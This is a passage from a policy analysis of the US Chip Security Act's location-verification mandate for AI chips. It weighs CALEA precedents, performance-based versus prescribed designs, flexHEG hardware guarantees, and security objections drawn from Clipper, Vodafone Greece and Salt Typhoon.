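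Congress could make the law match these descriptions by applying a version of CALEA's design bar to Commerce and adding a safe harbor, along with a right to challenge standards that are too weak.

### Whether the bill forbids kill switches

Nvidia has said it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund responds that the bill "explicitly forbids these mechanisms". As evidence, it quotes a clause under which the bill may not be construed as requiring mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functionality, such as a kill switch or geofencing.

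That clause does not support the claim, because not requiring a kill switch does not forbid one. The clause also does not mention backdoors or spyware, and the June text's rules of construction are no stronger. The Foundation for American Innovation is more careful, and correctly says that opponents would be misrepresenting the bill if they said it called for GPS tracking, geofencing or kill switches.

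The case for leaving design to chipmakers supports a law that forbids Commerce to require a kill switch, but not one that forbids the kill switch itself. If Congress banned the feature, it would be imposing a design rule, and a chipmaker could not offer customers a way to disable stolen chips. CALEA's design bar contains no such ban.

The Action Fund also says that software for ping-based checks could not disable a chip or see what it was computing, and that the chip's owner would control the software. Engineers could build a check with those limits, but the more freedom companies have over design, the less certain it is that every check will have them. A law could include the limits in the result it requires, as CALEA does by requiring carriers to protect the privacy of communications not covered by a wiretap order.

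### Whether freedom of method secures accountability

Dorsey's claim about accountability has a sound basis. If Commerce prescribed a protocol and a chipmaker installed it correctly, the chipmaker could say it had done its job even if smugglers defeated the protocol the next month. A company that chose its own method would find it harder to blame the government if that method failed.

GeoComply points to financial sanctions as a model. The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control expects online financial companies to know where their users are and recommends using geolocation data. According to GeoComply, that office and other federal authorities have fined institutions billions of dollars over the past five years for serving people in sanctioned places. A company facing that risk has a reason to find a tool that works, regardless of which tool the government recommends.

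The June text requires a mechanism that enables reliable verification, but it does not make a company pay whenever one of its chips reaches China. A company could therefore satisfy the Act with an acceptable mechanism, even if that mechanism later missed a diversion.

Cost could also push companies towards weak mechanisms. At the 1994 hearing, Berman warned that if the telecommunications industry had to pay all future compliance costs, it might accept solutions that "short-cut the privacy and security of telecommunications networks". He wanted the government to pay. The June text has no fund for chipmakers, so a company free to choose its own mechanism would have reason to pick the cheapest one Commerce would accept, which might be a signed declaration or an inspection arranged in advance.

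Companies may also lose sales if a mechanism works well. The Action Fund says that companies profit from every chip sold, wherever it ends up. It quotes David Sacks, whom it identifies as the White House AI czar, as saying that they "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable". But it answers fears of government surveillance by saying that the bill makes companies mainly responsible for verification. If the Fund is right about the profit motive, corporate control weakens the bill as well as protecting privacy.

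One reported case shows how a permitted method could fail. GeoComply cites a December 2025 report by the news site The Information, which said that DeepSeek had used chips first installed in data centers outside China. According to the report, server equipment companies inspected the installations, and someone then dismantled them and shipped the chips to China. The report is an allegation, but what it describes is plausible. Even if the inspectors counted every chip honestly, their inspection could not have shown where the chips would be a month later.

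The position therefore assumes that someone can tell a mechanism that works from one that works only on paper. Under CALEA, a failed wiretap eventually exposes faulty equipment, but chip verification has no equivalent test. If a mechanism detects no diversions for a year, that may mean that no chips were diverted or that it missed the ones that were. The people with physical control of a chip may also be trying to defeat the check, whereas the target of a wiretap rarely has access to the telephone company's switch.

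A mechanism does not have to be perfect to be useful, and the bill's sponsors acknowledge in a letter published by Senator Tom Cotton's office that "no tool is foolproof". But someone has to find out whether a given mechanism catches most diversions or almost none, preferably before smugglers do. Letting chipmakers choose their own designs makes this harder, because each new design needs its own assessment by someone who understands it and does not profit from the sale.

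## The case for a prescribed or certified design

The government could reduce the work of assessing each chipmaker's mechanism by prescribing a single design. Alternatively, it could let chipmakers keep their own designs but bar them from selling a chip until an outside body, rather than the company itself, has tested its mechanism and certified that it is good enough. CALEA neither prescribes a design nor requires certification before sale.

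### When performance standards fail

In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017), the legal scholar Cary Coglianese argued that the reasons for preferring performance standards remain largely theoretical. He warned that they can work poorly, especially when a regulator cannot adequately define, measure or monitor performance, but he did not conclude that regulators should never use them.

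Coglianese's essay for The Regulatory Review, *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017), describes how companies use the freedom performance standards give them. Some cheat, as Volkswagen did for seven years with its diesel cars. Others "teach to the test", meeting the letter of the standard as cheaply as possible while doing little for its purpose. A regulator can also measure too little. American regulators once required medicine containers that children could not open, and companies supplied containers that adults struggled with too. Many adults then left them open, which increased the risk of poisoning. Regulators took years to add a requirement that adults be able to open them. Coglianese accepts that any kind of rule can have these problems, but he thinks a narrow focus on one result can make some of them more likely.

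Accurate monitoring technology is also sometimes prohibitively expensive to develop, according to an Office of Technology Assessment warning cited by the political scientist Peter May (2004) in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*.

These cases suggest that a performance standard is risky when the regulator cannot measure the result cheaply, the company gains from a weak product, and no one discovers failures until after the harm. New Zealand's building industry met all three conditions in the 1990s.

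### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand replaced its detailed building rules with a performance-based code that came into force in 1993. Layton writes in *Regulating the Building Industry* that the aim was to encourage innovation and efficiency. Builders could use new methods as long as the building met the code's performance requirements. May writes that either the local council or a private certifier could confirm that a building complied, and that councils had to accept the private certificates. The law did not specify any inspections during construction.

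Many builders used new kinds of exterior cladding that let water into the timber frame. May reports estimates that up to 18,000 homes and many apartment buildings were affected. Later estimates are higher. Mosley (2025), in *Weathertightness, Economic Loss, Equity and Remedies*, gives a range from NZ$11.3 billion for 42,000 buildings to NZ$23 billion for 89,000.

Neither the councils nor the certifiers could tell whether the new cladding would keep water out, and the code gave them little detail on moisture. Developers saved money by using cheap methods, and they could choose where to build and who certified the result. May calls the outcome a "race to the bottom" in approval standards. The damage took years to appear. Mosley describes a complex of 61 townhouses in Auckland, built around 2000, whose systemic defects came to light in 2024. The sale price of a unit fell from $850,000 to about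 $420,000. The owners could not sue because New Zealand law bars such claims after ten years.

New Zealand's leaky-building crisis is weaker evidence for prescribing designs than it first appears. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen 2012) reports that many people see it as a "canonical example" of how not to implement performance-based regulation. But Vancouver and parts of the United States had similar trouble with cladding under more prescriptive codes, and Vancouver's authorities suspended use of the cladding until they had updated the code. May concludes that New Zealand's old rules would probably not have prevented the leaks, but that officials would very likely have dealt with them before they became a crisis.

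He blames the system around the standard, including poorly trained certifiers and lax review of new products. The official inquiries reached a similar view and endorsed the performance-based approach. *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, a study of New Zealand's building controls, describes the system the country adopted in 2004 as "still performance-based but more conservative".

The case therefore supports competent outside assessment more than a prescribed design. It also shows that certification can fail, since New Zealand had certifiers. May's later article, *Regulatory regimes and accountability* (2007), adds that weak accountability can lead to subtle forms of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

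### Applying the conditions to AI chips

The Commerce Department could easily confirm that a chip responds to a signal from a server, and measure how quickly. It would be much harder to establish that the response would still be accurate after months of skilled attacks on the chip, because a laboratory that fails to break a mechanism learns only that its own attacks did not work.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) identify a chip's private cryptographic key as the main weakness of remote location checks. The chip uses this key to prove its identity, so anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location. For example, a smuggler could load the key into a cheap device in Malaysia to respond in place of a chip now in China. A test that measured only location accuracy would not detect the substitution.

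A chipmaker that could lose sales by installing a strong mechanism also has worse incentives than a builder. A homeowner wants a dry house and will avoid a builder known for leaks, even if that reputation comes too late to help earlier customers. But a chip buyer may not want the location check. An honest buyer gains little from it unless it makes an export license easier to get, and a buyer who plans to resell the chips illegally wants it to fail.

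Chipmakers have a stronger incentive to secure features that customers want for their own protection. Some cloud customers already pay for "confidential computing", which uses hardware to encrypt data while a chip processes it. If a location check relied on the keys used for confidential computing, the chipmaker would already have reason to keep them safe.

Discovering a failure late matters more for chips than for houses. An owner can still repair a leaking wall, though at great expense. But if the United States learns that a location check failed only after a Chinese company has trained a powerful model on diverted chips, punishing the exporter won't undo the training.

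These conditions make a good case for outside testing before sale. Prescribing the design needs further justification, because a prescribed design can fail too. May notes that prescriptive systems favor rules that are easy to observe, so companies can end up accountable for the wrong things. An inspector can confirm that a chip has the required enclosure without knowing whether the enclosure keeps anyone out. Someone must still test the design before the government prescribes it.

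Certifying each company's design would take more expert review than prescribing a single design. If five companies submit five mechanisms, a certifier has to understand and try to break all five, and start again when a company changes its design. Under a prescribed design, experts could concentrate on one mechanism and then check that each company had built it correctly. Certification might be enough for American export controls, because Congress could require American chipmakers to give a certifier their confidential design documents, and only the American government would need to trust the result. Under an agreement between rival governments, each government would need to trust the result, and one government could not simply order the other's chipmakers to hand over their documents.

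### Why rival states might need a common design

Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit the computing power used to train any one AI model, and to check compliance using reports generated by the chips. China would have to trust reports from Nvidia chips in Texas, and the United States those from Huawei chips in Guizhou. An American certifier's approval would do little to reassure China, because the certifier and Nvidia might both be cooperating with the American government.

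Each side would worry about a hidden flaw. A chipmaker could make a small change to the circuits or firmware that let its government forge reports. The change could stay inactive until the chip received a secret command, so ordinary testing would not find it. A country that imported the chips would worry that a foreign company had hidden a way to spy on it or shut the chips down.

An inspector who sees only a finished chip and its test results cannot rule out either possibility. The inspector also needs the design documents, the source code, and a way to confirm that the factory built what the documents describe. If each company has a different design, inspectors have to repeat this work for every company. A government could cheat with just one compromised design by doing its forbidden work on the chips that had the flaw.

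*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) sketches a way to build this trust. Governments would share the design documents and source code of an existing security system, and experts from both sides would review each design decision and investigate any suspicious choice that the designers could not justify. Inspectors would then reverse-engineer samples of the manufactured parts, destroying them in the process, to check that they matched the documents. Later, the governments could draft an internationally approved design and oversee the facilities that made its key components.

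A common design would also help inspectors. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that data center inspectors might eventually check AI chips for tampering, including any secure enclaves or location tracking. This would be easier if inspectors could compare chips with one published reference design instead of a different confidential specification from each company.

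Petrie and colleagues, like Belfield, argue mostly from security needs. The conclusion about what form the law should take is inferred from their work. Their reasoning supports an open design more strongly than a single one. If three companies each published a complete design and admitted inspectors to their factories, a rival government could review all three. A single design would make the review cheaper and easier to repeat. Some uniformity would still be necessary because a large training run uses thousands of chips, and chips from different companies would need a common protocol to combine their reports into one claim about the whole run.

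### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The proposal by Petrie and colleagues, whose work the British research agency ARIA commissioned, shows what a common design might contain. They call it a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It would work as follows:

1. The manufacturer seals the AI chip, its memory and its other components in a tamper-proof enclosure, together with an extra "guarantee processor". One enclosure could also hold several AI chips.
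2. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It can read all the data and instructions that enter or leave the chip, as well as part of the chip's internal state.
3. The guarantee processor signs its reports with a private key and can encrypt them for a particular recipient. Many devices can combine their reports into a general claim, such as that a developer used less than a stated amount of computation to train a model. The recipient does not learn the exact amount.
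4. If someone tries to break into the enclosure, a tamper-detection system erases the secrets on both processors, including the private key. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. This system is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.
5. The guarantee processor can also enforce rules, if its firmware includes them. The power to set those rules could belong to the chip's owner, a group of governments or someone in between.
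6. The guarantee processor could require a firmware update at regular intervals, perhaps every three months, and block the AI chip until the owner installed it.

The guarantee processor could report a chip's approximate location, or stop the chip from working if it could not confirm that the chip was near trusted landmarks. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act does not direct Commerce to require the second option, which is a kind of geofencing. A reporting-only version would avoid some objections to a kill switch, although the enclosure would still erase the chip's secrets if someone broke in.

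Petrie and colleagues want the design to be fully open source and open to audit so that all sides can trust it. They suggest starting from open-source security projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, and encouraging companies to publish their own components, such as the processor that manages Nvidia's GPUs.

They are confident that "some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", but say early versions may have to compromise on security and support simpler rules. Strong physical security and sophisticated verification protocols could take several years. The protocols would then need continual adjustment as AI hardware and software changed, which could be slow and expensive. The first systems might rely on locks, seals and security cameras.

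Even a perfect flexHEG would leave some problems unsolved. Its guarantee processor could not determine, for example, whether someone using the chip to search software for weaknesses intends to repair them or exploit them. Petrie and colleagues also acknowledge that a global system for controlling computing power could invite serious abuse, and they propose to reduce that risk by requiring several major states to approve any rules.

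### How ready the technology is

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale, using published research rather than new tests. A mechanism is rated "currently deployable" if a working prototype or product exists, "near-term" if it needs engineering work but no fundamental research, "requires R&D" if it is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" if there is no clear way to build it. The table lists the ratings most relevant to a common design. Remote attestation, in the third and fifth rows, is a cryptographic proof of which chip is responding and what firmware it is running.

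| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Inspectors visiting data centers | Currently deployable |
| Location checks that use software and signal delays | Near-term |
| Remote attestation that builds on existing commercial features | Near-term |
| Location checks in hardware with strong tamper resistance | Requires R&D |
| Remote attestation that can withstand a hostile state | Requires R&D |
| Verifiable claims from a flexHEG | Requires R&D |
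| Training runs that need cryptographic approval from several parties | Speculative |

The mechanisms a treaty would need most are therefore among the least ready. Ansari repeats an earlier estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that deploying them widely enough would take another four years. The total is five and a half to eight years.

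Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about one version of the flexHEG. They think engineers could probably design and test it in less than two years and then retrofit it to existing chips. Retrofitting would avoid the wait for new chips to replace old ones, which may explain much of the difference. But they say the vast majority of the verification methods they reviewed need years of research, and they expect attacks from well-funded governments. They argue that physical access can often substitute for technology in the meantime. Inspectors could count the chips in a data center and install cameras to watch them.

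Specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy identified similar gaps at an August 2024 workshop. The workshop's report, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* by O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), lists protection against tampering, privacy, cost and the time needed for large-scale deployment as open problems.

On these timetables, a flexHEG would not qualify as one of the Chip Security Act's first mechanisms, which under the June text must be feasible on the day the law takes effect. Commerce could consider one in its later assessments, the last of which would come about five years after enactment, and could then allow up to two more years before requiring it.

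The evidence on whether chip designers could coordinate is mixed. O'Gara and colleagues note that a few companies dominate the hardware supply chain, with Nvidia leading in chip design, so a standards body would not need to bring together hundreds of firms. But they say that chip designs and data center networks vary and that mechanisms should adapt to different configurations, which favors a common set of functions over identical parts.

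There is also no agreed design. Ansari describes three competing ways to measure how much computation a chip performs. One spreads thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip, another uses the flexHEG's enclosed processor, and the cheapest adapts performance counters that Nvidia's H100 already has. Ansari considers the counters the weakest against a determined attacker, because Nvidia built them for debugging and firmware can access them. He suggests using them for domestic regulation, where cloud companies cooperate, and enclosed processors for international verification. Petrie and colleagues add that no existing standard covers tamper protection suitable for AI chips, so legislators would have no standard to cite if they wanted to prescribe one.

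### Shared flaws and slow revision

A single point of failure is most dangerous when the flaw enters before a chip leaves the factory. Ansari points out that even a well-equipped government could not economically alter thousands of chips one at a time, but a backdoor inserted during design, packaging or manufacturing would affect an entire production run. If several companies used the same supplier's component, a single backdoor in it could reach all their chips.

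Having a variety of designs offers less protection than it seems to, however. A smuggler who can use chips from several companies will choose the ones with the weakest mechanism, much as developers in New Zealand could choose a lenient certifier. A government cheating on a treaty could do the same. Variety limits the damage from any one flaw, but it also gives an attacker more designs in which to look for flaws. With a single open design, experts looking for flaws would at least all examine the same one, including experts working for rival governments.

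Lock-in is a stronger objection. Regular firmware updates could fix many problems in a flexHEG, but they could not repair the enclosure or replace circuits. Ansari cites a warning from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, that if a cryptographic method built into hardware becomes obsolete, the owner has to replace the hardware. And if several governments had to approve each update, a widely known flaw might stay unfixed while they negotiated.

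A law could reduce lock-in by prescribing only the parts that need to match, such as the reporting protocol and the tests that an enclosure must pass. Certification would leave companies more room to improve the rest, since a certifier could approve a better design without waiting for Commerce to amend a regulation. Petrie and colleagues also would have governments require a design, for certain uses, only late in their plan. They expect companies to first develop systems for commercial security and export compliance, and to correct major flaws after using them in real data centers.

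## The case against requiring any feature

A mandate makes chipmakers add something buyers did not ask for, whether Commerce prescribes the mechanism or lets chipmakers design their own. Some opponents of the Chip Security Act object to any such requirement, arguing that a feature added for the government gives attackers something new to exploit and makes foreign buyers suspicious of American chips. If they are right, it matters much less who designs the feature.

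### Nvidia's 2025 statement

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in its H20 chip, designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited claims by American experts that the chips could track users or be disabled remotely, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Nvidia denied that the chips had backdoors. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., repeated the denial in a blog post in early August, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

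In Nvidia's post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber argued that a secret backdoor is always a vulnerability, whatever its purpose. He said that kill switches create single points of failure, and that the law has wisely required companies to fix vulnerabilities, not create them. He compared a kill switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the buyer's parking brake.

Reber was writing about kill switches and backdoors and did not discuss a check that only reports a chip's location. He accepted optional software under the user's control, such as features for finding a lost phone, and said Nvidia supports monitoring tools that run with the user's knowledge and consent. A location check that the buyer knows about falls somewhere in between. It is not secret and disables nothing, but it is not optional if the law requires it.

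### Objections from industry and security groups

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warns that an attacker who found a flaw in a location check could learn where chips are in government, military and critical infrastructure systems, because companies sell the same chips in the United States and allied countries. The attacker might also be able to use the check to disrupt the chips. Because owners keep old chips running, the flaw could remain in working chips after the rules had changed.

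The Center also feared that the study of chip functionality, which later drafts dropped, could lead to a kill switch mandate. The June 2026 text exempts chips inside the United States, but a chipmaker might put the same firmware in every chip to avoid maintaining two versions. A flaw in that firmware would then affect American owners too.

Trade associations have put more weight on trust and on how little the technology has been tested. In a July 2025 letter to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) and TechNet called the tracking requirements "burdensome". They asked for a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" before any legislation, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. This is milder than rejecting every feature, since a mandate could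 follow a successful review. The following March, SIA (2026) still opposed "blanket mandates" for on-chip mechanisms and warned that they could undermine global trust in American semiconductors.

Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, another trade association, objects to the mandate more than to the feature. In DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, he accepts that companies may have "valid commercial reasons" to verify location. But he argues that a mandate would make it look as if the US government was tightening its control over American AI products, and that Chinese companies would then advertise theirs as tracking-free. Flynn calls foreign customers' existing worries about American technology unfounded, so his argument is about what buyers would believe, and a well-designed location check might not answer it.

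### How Nvidia's position changed

Transformer reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In October 2026 the company still described the known diversion as insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

On November 30, shortly before congressional hearings, Nvidia announced that it would require overseas "neocloud" providers, which specialize in renting out AI computing, to use its Fleet Intelligence tool in audits by BIS. Nvidia also signaled that it was open to government limits on exports to American adversaries, which The Standard called a notable shift. On December 3, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia chips into China, according to The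 Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted any.

The announcement did not endorse the Chip Security Act. Nvidia backed legislation on remote access to chips and offered to work with Congress on smuggling. It can change its own sales terms at any time, while a statute would bind it. Still, Reber's distinction between optional software and imposed controls is harder to maintain now that Nvidia makes some customers use a location tool for government audits. A cloud provider in Malaysia that distrusts location checks has little reason to trust them more when Nvidia requires them than when Congress does.

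### The Clipper chip

Both Nvidia and the Center cite the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency (NSA) designed and the government introduced in 1993. Clipper encrypted phone calls and data, but the government kept the means to decrypt them under a system called key escrow. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, reported a serious flaw in the design.

According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the flaw "allowed unauthorized access through this very backdoor". Blaze's paper, *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, describes nearly the opposite problem, in which a user could keep Clipper's encryption while shutting the government out. Blaze did not show that a stranger could listen to anyone's calls.

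Clipper is therefore weak evidence that government access features expose their users, but better evidence that the person holding a device can defeat such a feature. A smuggler holding a chip that has to report its location would have the same reason to try. The flaw was in the NSA's own design, so leaving the work to government experts did not prevent it.

Clipper also failed commercially. Only one commercial phone included it, according to the Center. The government did not require private companies to adopt it, so customers could choose something else. CSIS says that European and Asian firms advertised alternatives on privacy and sovereignty grounds and that American companies lost business, but it gives no figures. Buyers had more reason to avoid Clipper than they would have with a location check, because Clipper let the government decrypt their communications.

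### Vodafone Greece

For ten months in 2004 and 2005, someone wiretapped mobile phones on Vodafone Greece's network that belonged to about 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister. According to *CALEA Was a National Security Disaster Waiting to Happen* (2024), by the Tufts University computer scientist Susan Landau, the intruders planted rogue software on a switch with a wiretap interface. The interface followed European specifications modeled on CALEA's requirements.

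The wiretapping and the rogue software are well established. The claim that the intruders would have failed without the interface is a reasonable inference, because the switch already had the means to copy a call without the caller noticing. But the intruders also needed enough control of the switch to install their software, and they got it through a failure in how the switch was operated. The interface made the break-in far more damaging than it might have been.

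### Tests of American wiretap equipment

Landau also describes a 2005 study in which Blaze and his students deceived wiretapping equipment about a target's calls. Sherr, Blaze and colleagues (2009) then examined the standard CALEA interface in *Can They Hear Me Now?* and found that the target of a wiretap could prevent it from recording calls. They blamed poor choices in the interface's architecture and protocols. Both studies established weaknesses by experiment but did not show that criminals had used them.

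The industry's technical standard for CALEA, J-STD-025A, had another weakness that could have helped an intruder. According to Landau, it did not require authentication for access to intercepted calls or call data. CALEA did not require industry to leave authentication out, so the flaw came from the standard rather than the law's requirements. The law's safe harbor made the flaw worse, because a carrier that followed the standard counted as meeting all four capability requirements, including the one that protects other people's communications.

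The evidence from government tests is thinner and rests on one official's recollection. In 2011 Dickie George, a former technical director at the NSA, told Landau that the agency had found security problems in every CALEA-compliant switch it tested. Several large manufacturers had submitted switches because the Defense Department would not use them without a test. George's recollection does not establish how serious the problems were or whether they were in the wiretap interface or elsewhere in the switch. Landau infers that the switches the NSA did not test were probably insecure too.

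That year Landau also asked FCC staff whether their oversight of CALEA included threat modeling, the standard practice of identifying how an attacker might abuse a system. She says they needed most of the meeting to understand the question, then told her they had never thought about it. The NSA had found problems because military buyers required a test, but the FCC had not required one.

### Salt Typhoon

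In October 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hackers tied to the Chinese government, known as Salt Typhoon, had penetrated several American broadband providers and may have reached systems that the government uses for court-authorized wiretap requests. In a joint statement that November, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said the hackers had stolen customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, and copied some information that was subject to court-ordered law enforcement requests. The statement did not explain how the hackers got in.

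Critics of CALEA have gone further. Landau wrote that the breach "almost certainly" resulted from the Act, though she acknowledged that no technical details had come out. She points out that carriers now store wiretap orders more centrally, handle them with fewer people, and may send the results over the internet instead of leased lines. Some also rely on outside companies to deliver intercepted calls to the police, and she suggests that the breach could have come from one of those companies. Joe Mullin and Cindy Cohn of the Electronic Frontier Foundation were more cautious, writing that the hackers had "apparently compromised" the path built for law enforcement, as quoted in Reason (2024).

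Blaze told a House committee in April 2025 that something like Salt Typhoon was "inevitable", according to The Washington Times (2025). He reasoned, in a passage Schneier reproduces in *Arguing Against CALEA*, that CALEA's requirements have changed little in three decades while the networks that carry them out have changed radically. On this view, changes in the networks made dangerous a requirement that was tolerable in 1994.

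But hackers inside a telephone company can steal call records without a wiretap interface, and any company that answers court orders will hold some information about the targets. Landau's own examples support this. In the 1980s, before CALEA, the hacker Kevin Poulsen got into Pacific Bell's wiretap databases. In 2013 the *Washington Post* reported that Chinese hackers who breached Google had reached a database about American surveillance targets, although CALEA's capability requirements do not cover e-mail. CALEA did not create this problem, though it may have made such information easier to reach and put more of it in one place.

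### Section 105 and the duty to secure networks

CALEA's security clause, section 105, requires a carrier to ensure that nobody can activate an interception within its switching premises without lawful authorization and the deliberate involvement of one of its officers or employees. In 1997 the American Civil Liberties Union and two other civil liberties groups asked that CALEA's implementation wait until industry had settled its security procedures. Landau says work on the wiretap requirements went ahead anyway.

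In January 2025, after Salt Typhoon, the FCC ruled that section 105 also obliges carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access and interception. The ruling covered how carriers manage their networks as well as what equipment they use. According to Lide's *FCC Responds to Cybersecurity Threats with CALEA Ruling*, it made every unauthorized interception a violation of the carrier's obligations. In 2019 the FCC had applied section 105 more narrowly, to the risk that untrusted suppliers would use their equipment to spy on a carrier's switching premises. The FCC also proposed in 2025 requiring a broader group of companies to write cybersecurity plans and certify them each year. Commissioners Brendan Carr and Nathan Simington dissented.

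The ruling lasted ten months. In November 2025 the FCC, by then chaired by Carr, voted 2 to 1 to rescind it and withdraw the proposed rules. The majority concluded that the earlier commission had misread CALEA and pointed to security improvements that carriers had agreed to make voluntarily. Section 105 remains law, but the FCC no longer interprets it as a general duty to secure the network.

Congress mandated a feature and, in section 105, told carriers to protect it, but 30 years later the FCC was still disagreeing about how far that protection went. The June text of the Chip Security Act similarly directs Commerce to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity when it considers additional requirements. That instruction may achieve no more than section 105 did unless someone tests the mechanisms.

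### Whether the mandate or the design was at fault

Government engineers designed Clipper and industry committees wrote the CALEA standard, and both designs had serious flaws, so these cases give little reason to prefer one kind of designer over the other. CALEA's design bar kept the FBI from dictating equipment but did not make the equipment secure. The cases are better evidence that a feature built for someone other than the user is risky, whoever designs it.

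When the government extended CALEA to internet telephone services, Landau, Blaze and Steven Bellovin argued that companies were unlikely to pay for very secure wiretapping software, because they do not depend on it in their normal business. They added that few friendly outsiders can examine the software and report bugs, while criminals and spies who find bugs will keep quiet. Much of this applies to location checks, since an honest chip owner may never notice that a check has stopped working properly. It applies less if the check uses the same keys as confidential computing.

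None of these cases shows how much risk the mandate added. A wiretap interface that worked securely for 20 years would not have made the news, and telephone networks had other weaknesses. In 1997 a teenager broke into a Massachusetts telephone switch that did not require authentication and shut down Worcester's airport for six hours. Landau uses this attack to illustrate the danger of connecting the telephone network to the internet, not of wiretap interfaces.

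### How much a location check exposes

Supporters of the bill have a good reply to the comparison with wiretaps, which is that a location check exposes less. A ping-based check uses the delay in a chip's reply to calculate the farthest away the chip could be. As Transformer explains, this does not reveal the chip's exact location or the data it is processing, and it requires neither a kill switch nor a backdoor. An intruder who took over a wiretap interface could hear private conversations, while one who obtained the results of a location check would get a list of chips and their rough locations.

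That list could still be valuable to spies and thieves, because it would show how many advanced chips each company and foreign government owns, and in which countries. Landau was alarmed by Salt Typhoon even on the assumption that the hackers had seen only wiretap requests, because China could learn from them which of its agents the United States had discovered. The danger grows if one organization keeps the records for many sites. Fleet Intelligence uses open-source software that reads data from servers and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Outsiders can inspect the software on the servers, but attackers could target the cloud service. Commerce could reduce the harm from a leak by requiring verifiers to record only the country and delete old results.

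A location check might also give attackers a way into the chip. CSIS reports critics' concern that "calling home" creates openings for surveillance or sabotage. A program that only signs a reply gives an attacker little to exploit if it is written correctly, but a mistake could expose more than its designers intended. The added risk depends on the site. A data center that is already online and installs firmware updates would have one more program to secure, while an air-gapped one would have to open a connection that its owner had deliberately avoided.

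The June text allows Commerce to accept audits at such sites. An inspector who counts chips adds no code to them, so the security objection to on-chip features does not apply to audits. But audits create records of chip locations, which someone has to protect.

Supporters have more difficulty answering the objection that a narrow mandate could grow. In 1994 FBI Director Louis Freeh told Congress that CALEA would apply to telephony and not to the internet. In 2003 the FBI asked the FCC to extend it to internet telephone services, and the FCC agreed two years later. Representative Foster has already said he will propose a stricter law next year, according to Infobae. The law would require a license to operate an advanced processor, and each processor would have to verify its license before connecting.

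Foster's proposal could work much like a kill switch if it made processors unusable without a valid license. Congress could pass such a law without first requiring location checks, but the law would be easier to carry out if the keys, servers and reporting rules for those checks already existed. Supporters are right that a location check cannot disable a chip, but opponents can reasonably worry about what a later Congress would add to it.

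### Buyers' trust and other ways to stop smuggling

Foreign buyers might avoid American chips even if the location check were harmless, but there is little evidence of how many would. China summoned Nvidia when no American law required location checks, so rejecting the Chip Security Act would not by itself remove the suspicion. CSIS points to Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which have reconsidered buying F-35 fighter jets partly because of American control through embedded software. But rising costs and a desire for strategic autonomy also influenced those governments, and buying fighter jets is very different from buying data center chips. Companies that support the bill strongly dispute that it would hurt sales abroad, according to a 2026 news story, *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*.

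Nvidia's new requirement may provide better evidence. If many neocloud providers switch to Chinese chips because of it, the trade associations' warning will look much stronger. If they install the tool and keep buying, it will be harder to argue that location checks themselves drive customers away, although Flynn could still say that a government mandate would be worse.

Any lost sales also have to be weighed against the sales that location checks might save. According to The Standard, Nvidia said in July that the proposal behind Commerce's limits on shipments to Southeast Asia could have "a material impact on our business".

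Opponents would rather strengthen BIS's enforcement. Flynn wants Congress to give the agency more money and staff. CSIS also recommends posting American officials at smugglers' transit points, sharing data with foreign customs authorities, and having the National Institute of Standards and Technology review any chip-level control before Congress requires it. Better enforcement would help whether or not Congress required location checks, and it would add no code to the chips.

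But inspectors need to know where to look, and the owner has to let them in. Huang told senators that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore customer under criminal investigation for alleged smuggling, after Nvidia was unable to inspect some shipments. He said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. The Korea Times also quotes him saying that the chips that reached China came from "our customers' customers' customer". A larger BIS would still have to identify those later buyers, who may have no contract with Nvidia.

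## Who decides whether a design is good enough

When a law states only an outcome, someone has to decide whether a design achieves it. Under CALEA, that decision went from an industry committee to the FCC, then to a federal appeals court, and back to the FCC. The parties settled what carriers had to provide only in 2002, more than three years after the Act's original deadline of October 25, 1998.

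### The FBI's interface document

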